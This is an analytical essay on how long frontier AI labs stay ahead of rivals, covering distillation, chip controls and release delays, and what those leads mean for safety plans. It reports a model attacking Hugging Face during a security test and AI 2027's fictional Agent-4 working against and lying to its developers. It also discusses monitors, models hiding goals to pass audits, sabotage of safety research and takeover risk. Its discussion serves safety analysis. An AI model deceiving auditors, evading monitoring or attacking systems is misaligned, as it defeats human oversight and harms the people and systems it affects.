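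DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not replied in public when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared in February. The best counterarguments have come from outsiders, who mostly accept that the copying happened but dispute how much it matters. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Lambert calculated that Moonshot and MiniMax could have collected 150 to 400 billion tokens (a token is a word or part of one). That is enough to improve a model meaningfully, since a comparable dataset for the open model Olmo 3 had only 20 billion tokens, but DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were too few to matter. He did not consider distillation a crucial factor for the Chinese labs, and doubted that anyone could easily express its effect as a number of months.

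His main reason is the growing role of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and learns from its own successes and failures. Another model's answers can give it a good start, but it still has to make its own attempts, and generating them takes most of the compute. The strongest model also isn't always the best teacher. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, agrees that the effect of distillation has been oversold and that Chinese progress would not slow massively without it.

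Epoch AI is less dismissive of distillation. When DeepSeek trained smaller Qwen models on R1's outputs, the students needed several times less compute to reach a given score on GPQA, a science test, and the saving on a mathematics test was far greater. Training on about 4 billion tokens was enough to produce these gains. The students still fell short of R1, which scored 71.5 percent on GPQA, compared with 62.1 percent for the 32-billion-parameter student and 33.8 percent for the smallest. Across many subjects, Epoch AI thinks distillation might cut the compute needed several times over, but probably not tenfold. It calls its own evidence shoddy, and the comparisons mix savings in data with savings in model size. Still, a threefold saving would cut the 13 months in the example above to under seven, which is close to the lags that researchers have measured.

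Kimi K3 is a reason to treat the government's account with some caution. The agencies say Moonshot trained it on significant amounts of data from Claude Fable 5, but Moonshot announced Kimi K3 only 37 days after Anthropic released Fable 5. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, thinks Fable 5 probably came too late to have any effect. Anthropic's September report mentions only one distillation case involving a model of that class, and the attempts on Fable it describes were by Z.ai, not Moonshot. The agencies also list GPT-5 among the teachers for DeepSeek's R1 and V3, although OpenAI released GPT-5 seven months after R1. The agencies may have meant later versions of R1 and V3.

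Anthropic has the logs, so its counts are probably the best evidence of the scale. It also has an interest in the outcome. In a 2026 policy paper, it urged America and its allies not to make it easier for China to catch up. Neither its counts nor the agencies' claims show how many months a follower gained.

### Staff and spies

Researchers who move between labs carry ideas with them, including unpublished ones. Epoch AI gives the example of researchers leaving OpenAI for the French company Mistral. But richer labs also hire from poorer ones, and they pay more. A junior researcher earns about $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. The flow of talent to the United States may be weakening, though. According to The Next Web (2026), Stanford's *AI Index* found that the migration of AI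 talent to the country had fallen by 89 percent since 2017.

No one has worked out how many months of its lead a lab loses when a researcher leaves for a rival. The most suggestive case is Meta, which hired heavily from other labs and then cut its lag from almost 19 months to two with Muse Spark. Meta already had plenty of chips before the hiring, so the new staff are one plausible cause among others. If hiring can help a Californian company this much, it matters more for competition between American labs than for the gap with China.

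Theft could close a gap faster than anything else, because whoever steals a model's weights has the model that day. Daniel Kokotajlo, the founder of the AI Futures Project, told the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez in September 2025 that security staff at the leading companies assume the Chinese Communist Party has already penetrated those companies and could take what it really wanted. This is a second-hand report of what unnamed people assume, and Kokotajlo named no stolen model. The best Chinese models have come out months behind the American frontier, which is some evidence that Chinese companies have not regularly built on stolen weights. If they had, their models should at times have matched the frontier. The delay doesn't rule out that a spy agency stole weights for its own use, or that a developer stole only code and training methods.

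### What could make leads longer

Followers depend on chips, and the American government has been trying to cut off the supply. *AI* (Parekh, 2026) lists three things Chinese developers have relied on: smuggled Nvidia chips, Nvidia chips rented in data centres outside China, and the outputs of American models. *The great game of squeezing AI compute access has intensified* (Lim, 2026) reports that on 16 November 2026 the government announced rules against the rentals, which stop overseas data centres with advanced AI chips from serving companies headquartered in China.

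There are signs of a shortage. In November, DeepSeek put daily limits on free users. Tencent said its next model would be late, and an analyst at Counterpoint Research blamed the chip controls, according to EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026). But no measured gap reflects the new rules yet. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro twelve days before the announcement, and a model trained under the rules would take months to appear.

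The earlier formula gives a rough idea of what could happen. In each case below, the follower starts with a tenth of the leader's compute, and the compute needed falls by a factor of three each year.

| Follower's compute | With a threefold saving from distillation | Without distillation |
|---|---|---|
| Triples every year | 6.6 months | 12.6 months |
| Stops growing | 13.2 months | 25.2 months |

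These are illustrations, not forecasts, and the bottom row is extreme because Chinese companies would keep getting some chips from smugglers and from domestic makers such as Huawei. Epoch AI expects export controls to keep the gap from narrowing much for two or three years, but is much less certain after that, because China may catch up in making chips. The controls also depend on American politics. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the government had planned to put more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, on a trade blacklist, but held back to avoid a quarrel with Beijing.

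Restricting access to models looks harder than restricting access to chips. Uren describes a grey market in which resellers offer Chinese customers American models at 70 to 90 percent below the official price. They can charge so little partly because they also sell records of the conversations. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) likewise suggests that companies can stop direct copying more easily than the trade in other people's conversations. Uren thinks export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models would probably have worked, but only because they kept nearly everyone from using the models. The government lifted the controls at the end of June.

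One careful company can't do much to keep a skill from spreading if a competitor sells a model that is almost as good. Anthropic has kept its Mythos models from the general public and has seen no attempts to distill them. Yet in September, about five months after launching Mythos Preview, it warned that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 rivalled Claude Mythos in hacking. Z.ai had first tried to copy Fable's cyber skills, but Fable's safeguards spoiled the results. It then turned to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and to another American lab's best model, which Z.ai's staff thought had weaker safeguards.

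User data might give the leaders a more lasting advantage. Lambert expects it to become the first technical area where closed labs can clearly dominate. Millions of people use their coding agents for real work, and the labs can train new models on what succeeded and what didn't. But Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* notes that large Chinese companies have rich data of their own, such as Xiaomi's from its devices and ByteDance's from video. No study has yet separated the effect of user data from the labs' other differences.

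The leaders' budgets keep growing too. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. Larger budgets alone have not lengthened leads so far. The capital spending of the largest American cloud companies has quadrupled since GPT-4 came out, according to Epoch AI, but open-weight models are closer to the frontier now than they were then. The followers would fall back if their own budgets stopped keeping pace. China's six leading AI companies earn only about 10 percent of what OpenAI and Anthropic together earn from AI, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. Lambert expected Chinese open-weight labs to have trouble raising money as early as late 2026, and their models to show the effect three to nine months later. His forecast and the chip rules both suggest a wider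 gap in 2027, so if one appears, it will be hard to tell whether funding or the rules caused it.

Leaders could also use their best models to speed up their own research. Epoch AI thought in April that the gains were perhaps noticeable but not yet game-changing. If the gains grow, the leaders could pull away without a larger advantage in compute. But as long as the models are on sale, followers can use them too. According to Anthropic, Alibaba used Claude to help develop its infrastructure for building models.

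### Whether anyone has tested a secret project

MIRI's safe project keeps its results, code and weights to itself. The leads on record belonged to companies that announced what their models could do, sold access to them and lost staff to their rivals. Those leads are therefore a poor test of how long a secret project could stay ahead.

Labs have become more secretive about their methods since 2023. OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4's size, architecture or training data, and it hid o1's full reasoning from users. Google at first showed the reasoning of its Gemini models but later hid it too, and Lambert thinks this was probably for fear of distillation. Leads did not get longer. Rivals matched o1-preview in 4.3 months, compared with almost a year for GPT-4. Secrecy may still have slowed them, because the number of well-funded competitors grew over the same years and could have hidden the effect.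 But hiding the method seems to gain a developer little while it keeps selling the product.

AlphaFold 2 comes closer to what MIRI had in mind, because outsiders had neither the program nor the details of how it worked. A small team with modest compute still closed most of the gap in seven months. But DeepMind had announced its success and described the general approach. A project that wanted to avoid giving rivals even that much information would have to hide its success while employing hundreds of people and buying enormous numbers of chips.

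Full secrecy would end distillation, since nobody can copy the answers of a model they can't query. In the example above, that extends the lead over a follower with a tenth of the compute from under seven months to almost 13. Secrecy helps much less against an American lab with as many chips and equally good researchers, which may find the same method independently. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez that if OpenAI were keeping a breakthrough secret today, OpenAI or some other company would probably have it in a product six months later. Secrecy also doesn't stop costs from falling, and it makes the weights more tempting to steal.

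The leaders can afford so much compute largely because they have customers, or investors who expect them to have customers. A project that sold nothing would also need a government or an extremely patient investor to pay for it, and it would have no data from users. A company is more likely to sell its models for years and close off access only when AGI is near. Yudkowsky predicted a lead of about three months in roughly this case, and the short leads between American labs suggest that he wasn't far off. No recorded case tests his other estimate, that a developer might have a two-year lead if it really kept the technology from spreading.

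## Unreleased models and the time before release

Nearly all the gaps in the earlier sections are between public releases. A company can use its model for research before releasing it, so a careful project's lead starts earlier than the public record suggests. But its rivals also have their models before releasing them.

### Correcting for the delay

Suppose the leader reaches some level of capability on date *L* and releases the model *a* months later, while a follower reaches the same level on date *F* and releases its model *b* months later. The public gap is the time between the two releases, (*F* + *b*) − (*L* + *a*). The actual lead is *F* − *L*, so

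true lead = public gap + leader's delay − follower's delay

The numbers in this table are illustrative, in months.

| Public gap | Leader's delay | Follower's delay | True lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 5 | 1 | 10 |
| 6 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 6 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 2 | −0.75 |

Only the difference between the delays matters. In the last row, the true lead is negative because the company that released second had the capability about three weeks before its rival. Correcting for the delays can therefore reverse the order of close competitors. Claude Fable 5.2 came out at most eight days before GPT-6.2 Astra. If OpenAI held its finished model two weeks longer than Anthropic did, OpenAI had that level of capability first.

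Changes in release delays can also distort trends. If leaders go from holding a model for seven months to holding it for one, and followers' delays stay the same, the public gap grows by six months even though the true lead hasn't changed. If the public gap instead stays level, the true lead has shrunk by six months.

The formula works only if "having" a capability means the same thing for both companies. A language model first goes through pretraining, the long stage in which it learns to predict text, and then further training that makes it useful and teaches it to refuse some requests. Measuring one company's delay from the end of pretraining and the other's from the finished model would exaggerate the difference between the two delays.

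### How long leaders have held models

In *How useful is the information you get*, an essay from the AI safety group Redwood Research, Buck estimates the delays before release for GPT-4, o1 and Claude Mythos Preview. Epoch AI lists two dates for o3. The evidence for Claude 3.5 Sonnet is a January 2025 remark by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that the company had trained the model 9 to 12 months earlier.

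| Model | Earliest known milestone | What the public got | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | End of pretraining, August 2022 | Release, March 2023 | About 7 months |
| o1 | An early version called Q*, November 2023 | Release of o1-preview, September 2024 | 10 months |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Training, early 2024 | Release, June 2024 | 2 to 5 months |
| o3 | Announcement, 20 December 2024 | Release, 16 April 2025 | 3.8 months |
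| Claude Mythos Preview | First use inside Anthropic | Test results, April 2026 | 1 month |
| GPT-6 Astra | Internal cyber tests, early August 2026 | Release, 3 September 2026 | At least 4 weeks |

An average of these figures would mean very little because they start at different stages of development. OpenAI still had months of training to do on GPT-4 in August 2022. Q* shows that OpenAI had the idea behind o1 in November 2023, but not that it had a model as good. The figure for o3 is probably too short, since the model must have existed before OpenAI announced it. If Amodei meant the second version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from October 2024, Anthropic's delay was six to nine months.

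Kokotajlo guessed in 2025 that companies announce a capability three to nine months after they have it. Buck thinks delays have shortened because competition pushes companies to release a model soon after training and testing it. In *The Hidden AI Frontier*, Acharya and Delaney saw delays growing in 2025. Their example was an OpenAI model that performed at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad and was still months from release when GPT-5 came out that August.

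Public evidence from 2026 favors Buck. According to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the company's most capable model on 15 July was the unreleased "Model 2", which was only slightly better overall than Mythos 5, launched in June. On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model, Retraction Watch reported. If that model became GPT-6.2 Astra, it was five or six weeks from release. However, this evidence wouldn't include a model kept completely secret for a year, so the known cases probably make delays look shorter than they are.

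Even a short delay between announcement and release can change a measured lead a lot. Kimi K2.5 passed o3's score 9.4 months after OpenAI released o3, but 13.2 months after OpenAI announced it. Grok 4, the first American rival to match o3, did so 2.8 months after the release and 6.6 months after the announcement. In the public ranking, Google took first place from OpenAI in March 2025 with Gemini 2.5 Pro, but OpenAI had announced the stronger o3 three months earlier. OpenAI may have kept improving o3 until its release in April, so the version announced in December was not necessarily as good as the one Epoch AI scored.

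Kimi K3.1 Pro, which passed Claude Fable 5 on one index, came out seven months after the launch of the comparable Mythos Preview. Anthropic had used Mythos Preview internally for about a month before launch, so the lag from Anthropic's first internal use is about eight months, minus however long Moonshot had Kimi K3.1 Pro before releasing it.

### The missing figure for Chinese labs

Nobody has published evidence on how long Chinese labs usually hold finished models before release. Epoch AI's data list separate publication and release dates, but the two are the same for most Chinese open-weight models. This shows only that the companies announce a model when they publish its weights. They could have finished it a week or four months earlier.

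METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is the best outside look inside the labs, but it covers AI agents used internally at only Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, so it doesn't show what Chinese companies have yet to release. Z.ai offered GLM-5.3 to selected security partners in August 2026, so Chinese companies may not always release a model to everyone at once.

There is some reason to expect followers' delays before release to be short. Their models lose value quickly as better ones come out, and a company that publishes the weights doesn't need enough chips to serve every user itself. If so, the gaps between public releases understate the American lead. This argument rests only on incentives, though, and a shortage of chips could slow followers' final training and testing.

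The formula still gives an upper limit. A follower's delay can't be less than zero, so the true lead is at most the public gap plus the leader's delay. With a public gap of six months and a leader's delay of one to three months, the lead is at most seven to nine months. With Kokotajlo's range of three to nine months for the leader's delay, the limit rises to between 9 and 15 months. A lead of more than a year over the best open-weight models would therefore require leaders' delays towards the upper end of his range and fast releases by the followers.

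Buck's own estimate of what outsiders miss is smaller. Buck guesses that a well-connected safety researcher who joined a leading lab would learn about as much as from seeing public information and rumors 2.5 months early. This is a judgement about how useful the information is for safety, not a measurement of capability. Buck expects the advantage to grow if one company pulls ahead by using AI to speed up its research, because that company would be under less pressure to release its best models and each month of delay would hide more progress.

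METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) bears on that possibility, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found informative because it could help other developers move faster. Outsiders therefore can't use that evidence to judge whether Anthropic's private lead is growing. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, though both METR and Anthropic's researchers were very unsure how to interpret the evidence.

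### How OpenAI spent August 2026

A lead helps safety only if the company uses the extra time for safety work. When OpenAI launched GPT-4, it said that it had spent six months making the model safer and more aligned. That is a long time by current standards, but much of this work also made GPT-4 better at following instructions, which customers pay for, so nobody outside OpenAI can say how much of that time the company gave up for safety alone.

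The slowdown in the summer of 2026 is much better documented. In July, during a security test, OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, a real company that hosts AI models. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, a separate unreleased model. OpenAI uses this label for a model that can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI's own rules required it to slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards.

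OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* followed on 18 August and gave both events as reasons for going slower. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that the company was also moving resources towards safety. The most detailed account is Liu (2026), *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Liu reported that OpenAI had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its newest models intended for release. Some of that training had resumed by 19 August, but the largest planned run was still on hold. OpenAI was using smaller runs to observe how the models behaved and test its safeguards.

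OpenAI also built a new monitoring system that is supposed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity. The company estimated that monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing power needed to run the models it watches. A ten-week training run would take twelve weeks if running those models used all of its computing power and OpenAI added no chips. The estimate is a rare published figure for the computing power a safeguard needs, but it covers only one safeguard, and a monitor can detect misbehavior without improving the model's goals.

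OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the warning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as the company's first model to reach the critical level. According to Fortune (2026), only a handful of partners got Astra's most advanced cyber capabilities. For other users, OpenAI had trained Astra to refuse harmful requests more reliably and added further protections. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI admitted the limits would also block some legitimate security work.

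Liu quotes commenters who doubted the company's account. Some thought it was marketing, and one suggested that labs could start using safety pauses to explain disappointing training runs. An outsider can't easily tell a real safety pause from an excuse. On the other hand, the pause came at an awkward time for OpenAI. Its revenue had grown only 18 percent from the first quarter to the second, to $6.7 billion, while Anthropic reported more than $11.5 billion, and some investors were already disappointed.

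The slowdown was probably real, but it doesn't seem to have set OpenAI back much. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the training pause would affect later releases, not the model due soon. OpenAI already had Astra, so it may have slowed down knowing it was about to retake first place from Anthropic. A company that sees itself falling behind would find it harder to slow down.

The incident with Hugging Face also shows why holding back a release isn't enough. Based on later tests, OpenAI believed that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the attack, which suggests that the models had weaker safeguards inside the company. OpenAI acknowledged that a misaligned model can do harm during internal development as well as after release. MIRI's worst case doesn't depend on a release either. If a company delays releasing a model while using it to build the next one, the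 delay could lead to a more dangerous system sooner.

### Anthropic's delay and METR's reviews

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reports that Amodei lists the delay of Mythos among the costly things Anthropic has done for safety. The general public did not get Fable 5 until about two months after Mythos Preview launched. Anthropic gave up sales in that time, though Mowshowitz suspects that other considerations forced the decision in several of the cases on Amodei's list.

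Outside testers have had much less time with the models. Before Mythos 5 launched in June, METR (2026) tested it on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, which were not hard enough to set an upper limit on what the model could do. METR concluded that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but said it would need more time, more tests and more information from Anthropic to be more confident. For Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had ten business days of access, Anthropic's own scores on 212 benchmarks and an interview with a member of Anthropic's staff. Anthropic could edit the summary, although METR approved the final version.

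METR has also reviewed Anthropic's broader case that its models are safe. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July 2026. Their main reason was that the models' capabilities were limited, not that Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training had worked. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

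The review was fairly lightweight, and the reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or remove parts of it but did neither, which makes the criticism more credible than an approved summary would be.

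Two weeks later, after seeing far more private data, METR published a second review, this time of the risk that AI systems take over AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

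For a careful project, these findings matter more than the length of any delay. If today's models are safe mainly because they are weak, their safety record is poor evidence of whether a developer could align a much stronger model, however long it held that model back. METR's evidence is also limited to what a few people could examine in a short time, and it doesn't show that Anthropic's alignment training fails.

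### Promises that depend on rivals

Company safety frameworks are the closest thing to a public promise to use a lead. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

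In a list of complaints that Mowshowitz reprints, the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin says the third version of Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, drops the company's unilateral commitments to slow down or stop if it can't show that the risks are acceptable. Calvin adds that a second, weaker framework has no binding rules on how the company uses models internally. Amodei defended both changes as necessary for flexibility. He also argued that Anthropic can raise standards across the industry much more effectively if it stays at the frontier.

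The case for making a lab's restraint depend on what its rivals do is that stopping alone may achieve little if a competitor already sells a model with the same dangerous skill. This argument is much weaker for misalignment, because each lab that builds a system it can't control adds its own chance of disaster, whatever the others have done.

Such a promise also requires a company to judge its rivals correctly, and their best models may be secret. Buck has heard that while OpenAI was keeping its method for training reasoning models quiet, it wrongly assumed that other companies already knew about it. A leader that makes this mistake could rush unnecessarily. OpenAI's clause partly avoids the problem because it refers to systems that a rival has released.

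Some employees have concluded that the companies won't slow down enough. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, he warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called the company's culture "broken", Digital Market Reports wrote. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and slows down when needed. The events of August support its claim about slowing down, at least for a pause of a few weeks.

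A longer pause may need an agreement. Altman told OpenAI's staff in September that the company might coordinate a voluntary pause with rival labs, though getting them to agree could be difficult (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*).

In August, OpenAI faced dangers it knew how to reduce by isolating its models better, monitoring them and restricting who could use their cyber skills. No lab has publicly said that its next model might kill everyone and that it has no idea how to prevent this. A two-week pause doesn't show whether a company in that position would stop for two years, especially if it thought a rival was one month behind.

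## How long a lead would have to be, and what the gaps imply

Estimates of how far the best Chinese and open-weight models trail the frontier differ by a few months, while researchers' estimates of the extra time needed for safety range from almost none to decades.

### Stated margins beside measured leads

Under Yudkowsky's 2017 rule, the minimum lead shrinks as the finish gets closer, so applying it today requires guessing how much time is left. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo's median date for the full automation of AI research is the end of 2028, which leaves two years. If a corner-cutting project could finish about then, a careful one needs a lead of at least a year. MIRI polled most of its researchers in the fall of 2023, and their median estimate was that AGI was nine years away. On that estimate, almost six years remain, and the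 minimum lead is two years.

Other margins come from scenarios and plans. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) is a fictional forecast in which an American company called OpenBrain stops to fix its AI while its Chinese rival is two months behind, and takes about three months to produce an aligned model. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (July 2026) presents a recommended scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Ryan Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2040*, also wrote a plan for a lab with a lead of only 1 to 12 months, which *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* summarizes.

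The table compares these margins with the measured leads. The closest American rival took between eight days and 4.3 months to match the levels that leaders have set since September 2024. Estimates of how far the best Chinese or open-weight models trail range from about 3 to 10 months.

| Source of the margin | Margin | Does the lead over the closest American lab suffice? | Does the lead over the best Chinese lab suffice? |
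|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's rule, four or more years to go | 24 months | No | No |
| Yudkowsky's rule, two years to go | 12 months | No | No |
| Yudkowsky's rule, one year to go | 6 months | No | On some measures |
| Yudkowsky's rule, four months to go | 2 months | Sometimes | Yes |
| Soares, 2017 | More than 12 months | No | No |
| MIRI, 2017, for a design chosen for power | Several years | No | No |
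| *AI 2027*, slowdown ending | About 3 months | Sometimes | Yes, but only just on the lowest estimate |
| Greenblatt and Larsen's plan | 1 to 12 months | Sometimes enough to try it | Enough to try it |
| *AI 2040* | 10 years | No | No |

Leading developers also have their models for some time before release. Based on Kokotajlo's guess about those delays, the lead over China could be as long as 9 to 15 months, which might cover a margin of one year but not two. Accounting for the delays probably adds less to the lead over another American lab, which also delays its releases.

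Today's leads can cover some of the proposed margins, but the people who proposed those margins don't call them safe. Yudkowsky's two months are a minimum for a team that has kept up with its safety work. *AI 2027* doesn't recommend either of its endings, and Greenblatt and Larsen say their plan doesn't ensure a high degree of safety.

### Yudkowsky's forecast of short leads

In 2021, Yudkowsky expected somebody else to build AGI "3 months or 2 years" after the first developer. Almost any lead would fit that range, but he also made narrower predictions, including that the leader would be about three months ahead if developers kept publishing their work until AGI was near. American rivals matched o1-preview after 4.3 months, o1 after 3.2, o3 after 2.8 and GPT-5 after 3.4.

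In 2022, he expected that two years after the leading actor became able to destroy the world, five others would be able to as well. GPT-4 offers a harmless way to test this forecast. OpenAI released it in March 2023, and by March 2025 at least six other companies (Anthropic, Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Google and xAI) had released models as good or better. He also thought the technology would start to reach hobbyists after two years. Anyone could download a model at GPT-4's level after 16 months, though few people own a computer that could run it.

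Yudkowsky's forecast of how fast AI capabilities spread has done well on the systems that exist, but this doesn't show that a safe project needs a long lead. How soon rivals catch up depends on chips, ideas and copying. The lead a safe project needs depends on how much extra time alignment takes, and rivals could have matched GPT-4 just as quickly whether that is a week or thirty years. His success is a reason to take his other judgements seriously, but not a strong one, because rivals have copied many technologies and nobody has ever aligned an AGI.

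People who accept that leads are short still disagree about how much time safety requires and whether leads have to stay short.

### If no lead is long enough

MIRI no longer hopes for a careful project with a long lead. In its 2024 strategy update, it said alignment research was very unlikely to advance quickly enough to prevent human extinction. By the end of that year, it considered an extinction-level catastrophe extremely likely unless governments act together to suspend frontier research. Its main goal is now an international agreement to halt progress toward AI smarter than humans until people understand such systems far better and can keep them out of the hands of malicious or careless users. Yudkowsky has described the minimum as an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large new training runs, with real enforcement. If governments aren't ready for that, MIRI wants them to build an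 "off switch", the laws and technical means to shut down a dangerous project or the whole field later.

The measured leads support this conclusion even if Yudkowsky's figures are much too high. If his minimum were halved, a careful project with two years to go would still need a six-month lead. Since GPT-4, no American lab has held a lead that long over its American rivals. A pause in the United States alone couldn't safely last longer than the country's lead over China, so the remaining option is to stop everybody.

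A halt may also depend on fewer things going right. *We need breadth-first AI safety plans* lists eight conditions that Google's April 2025 safety plan needs, and rates "Off Switch and Halt", a plan by Barnett and Scher of MIRI, as depending on the fewest conditions. If eight independent conditions each have a 90 percent chance of holding, the chance that all of them hold is 43 percent. But having fewer conditions is no advantage if one of them, such as an agreement between the United States and China to stop, has only a 5 percent chance of holding.

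MIRI's argument now barely depends on the length of the lead. According to the 2024 update, Soares and Yudkowsky think humanity shouldn't attempt to align such systems at its current level of ability. They would first enhance human intelligence, for instance by uploading minds to computers, and leave alignment to the resulting smarter people. On that view, a developer two years ahead of everybody would have no safe way to use the time. Longer leads wouldn't have changed MIRI's position, so the main reason to accept it can't be that leads are short. It has to be MIRI's judgement of how hard alignment is, which no measurement in this field tests.

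The better objection to a halt is that it has to last. Governments will probably refuse one, but MIRI already grants that its policy work is very unlikely to save the world, and says only that every other plan it knows of is even less likely to. The blogger Scott Alexander points out in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) that the nuclear treaties between the United States and Russia lapsed after a few decades, and that the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. Chips and algorithms would keep improving during a halt, and eventually somebody might train a dangerous AI on a university's hardware. If a halt collapsed after ten years and nobody had used the time well, the race would resume with better chips.

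### If safety costs little time

Optimists about ordinary machine-learning methods doubt that alignment adds much time. Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog describes a procedure that shows why it might not. The developers audit a model at several points in training, using many methods at once, including attempts to read its internal workings. If they find signs of misalignment, they quickly look for the approximate cause, rewind the fine-tuning (the later training that shapes a model's behavior) as far as necessary, and try again. Each failure then requires one more round of fine-tuning, whereas the team Soares imagined in 2017 lost its lead because it had to redesign or retrain large parts of its system.

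If the procedure works, small gaps do no harm and may even help, because labs that copy each other's methods within months can copy the safety methods too. In one of the ways Greenblatt and Larsen say their plan could end well, the leader finds a way to align AI that takes few resources and gives it to its competitors, who use it because it demands so little of them, and nobody has to win the race. *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)* argues that there is a nontrivial chance of avoiding an AI takeover even if the field of AI safety stops growing and makes no surprising discoveries.

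One participant in the discussion under *Plan 1 and Plan 2*, an essay about whether to stop the race or make it go well, gives further reasons for optimism. The participant isn't convinced by MIRI's claim that a powerful AI will resist correction. They think Claude seems to understand correction reasonably well, so a developer could train a model to accept correction and not raise its capabilities past the point where it stops doing so. They also see no particular reason to expect an explosive jump in capability, and without one, a developer would have less reason to fear that its next training run will be catastrophic.

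The weakest part of Anthropic's procedure is how it ends. The team repeats the cycle until, as best anyone can tell, the model is well aligned. But each repetition also favors models that pass the audits, and a model that has learned to hide its goals would pass them too. Soares had the same worry about teams that remove symptoms and so lose their warning signs, and METR's reviewers weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. If the model instead keeps failing in consistent ways, the procedure ends with the team changing its plans and trying to explain why alignment doesn't seem tractable. There is no limit on how long that could take, so the procedure is quick only if alignment turns out to be fairly easy.

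Sharing has the same weakness. Greenblatt and Larsen expect that if alignment still requires a lot of resources, competitors who are racing hard will choose not to use it. The optimists' conclusion about small gaps follows from their premise that alignment will require few resources, and the size of the gaps is not evidence for that premise.

### Spending a few months well

Other researchers think that alignment needs a great deal of work but that AI systems could do most of it, so that a lead of months would contain years of research. Greenblatt and Larsen's plan, which they call plan C, is the most detailed version. It assumes a responsible company that is 1 to 12 months ahead and willing to slow down for several months. The company proceeds as follows:

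1. It prepares until AI speeds up the labor in AI research about threefold.
2. It keeps improving its models and uses them for safety research, while guarding against sabotage by the models themselves.
3. It pauses when the models are capable enough to take over both AI research and safety research, and spends most of its lead on making them trustworthy.
4. It hands over the management of further development to the AIs, with some of the lead left so that they don't have to rush.

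The pause comes late because more research can be done in a month by then. If AI makes safety research *s* times as fast, a pause of *g* months yields *g* × *s* months of work at the human pace. A three-month pause would yield nine months of work at *s* = 3 and five years at *s* = 20. Waiting also raises the risk that the company loses control of its AIs before the pause, and Greenblatt and Larsen accept some of that risk in exchange for a more productive pause.

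The slowdown ending of *AI 2027* describes how such a pause might go. In the fall of 2027, OpenBrain's researchers find signs that Agent-4, their best system, is working against them. OpenBrain's Chinese rival, DeepCent, is two months behind. A committee of company and government representatives votes 6 to 4 to slow down. The company brings in several dozen outside alignment researchers, catches Agent-4 lying and shuts it down. OpenBrain then spends October training Safer-1, which makes AI research 20 times as fast, compared with 70 times for Agent-4. Safer-1 is still misaligned, but it thinks in readable English, so the researchers would notice any plot. By January 2028, they have used it to develop Safer-2, which is aligned.

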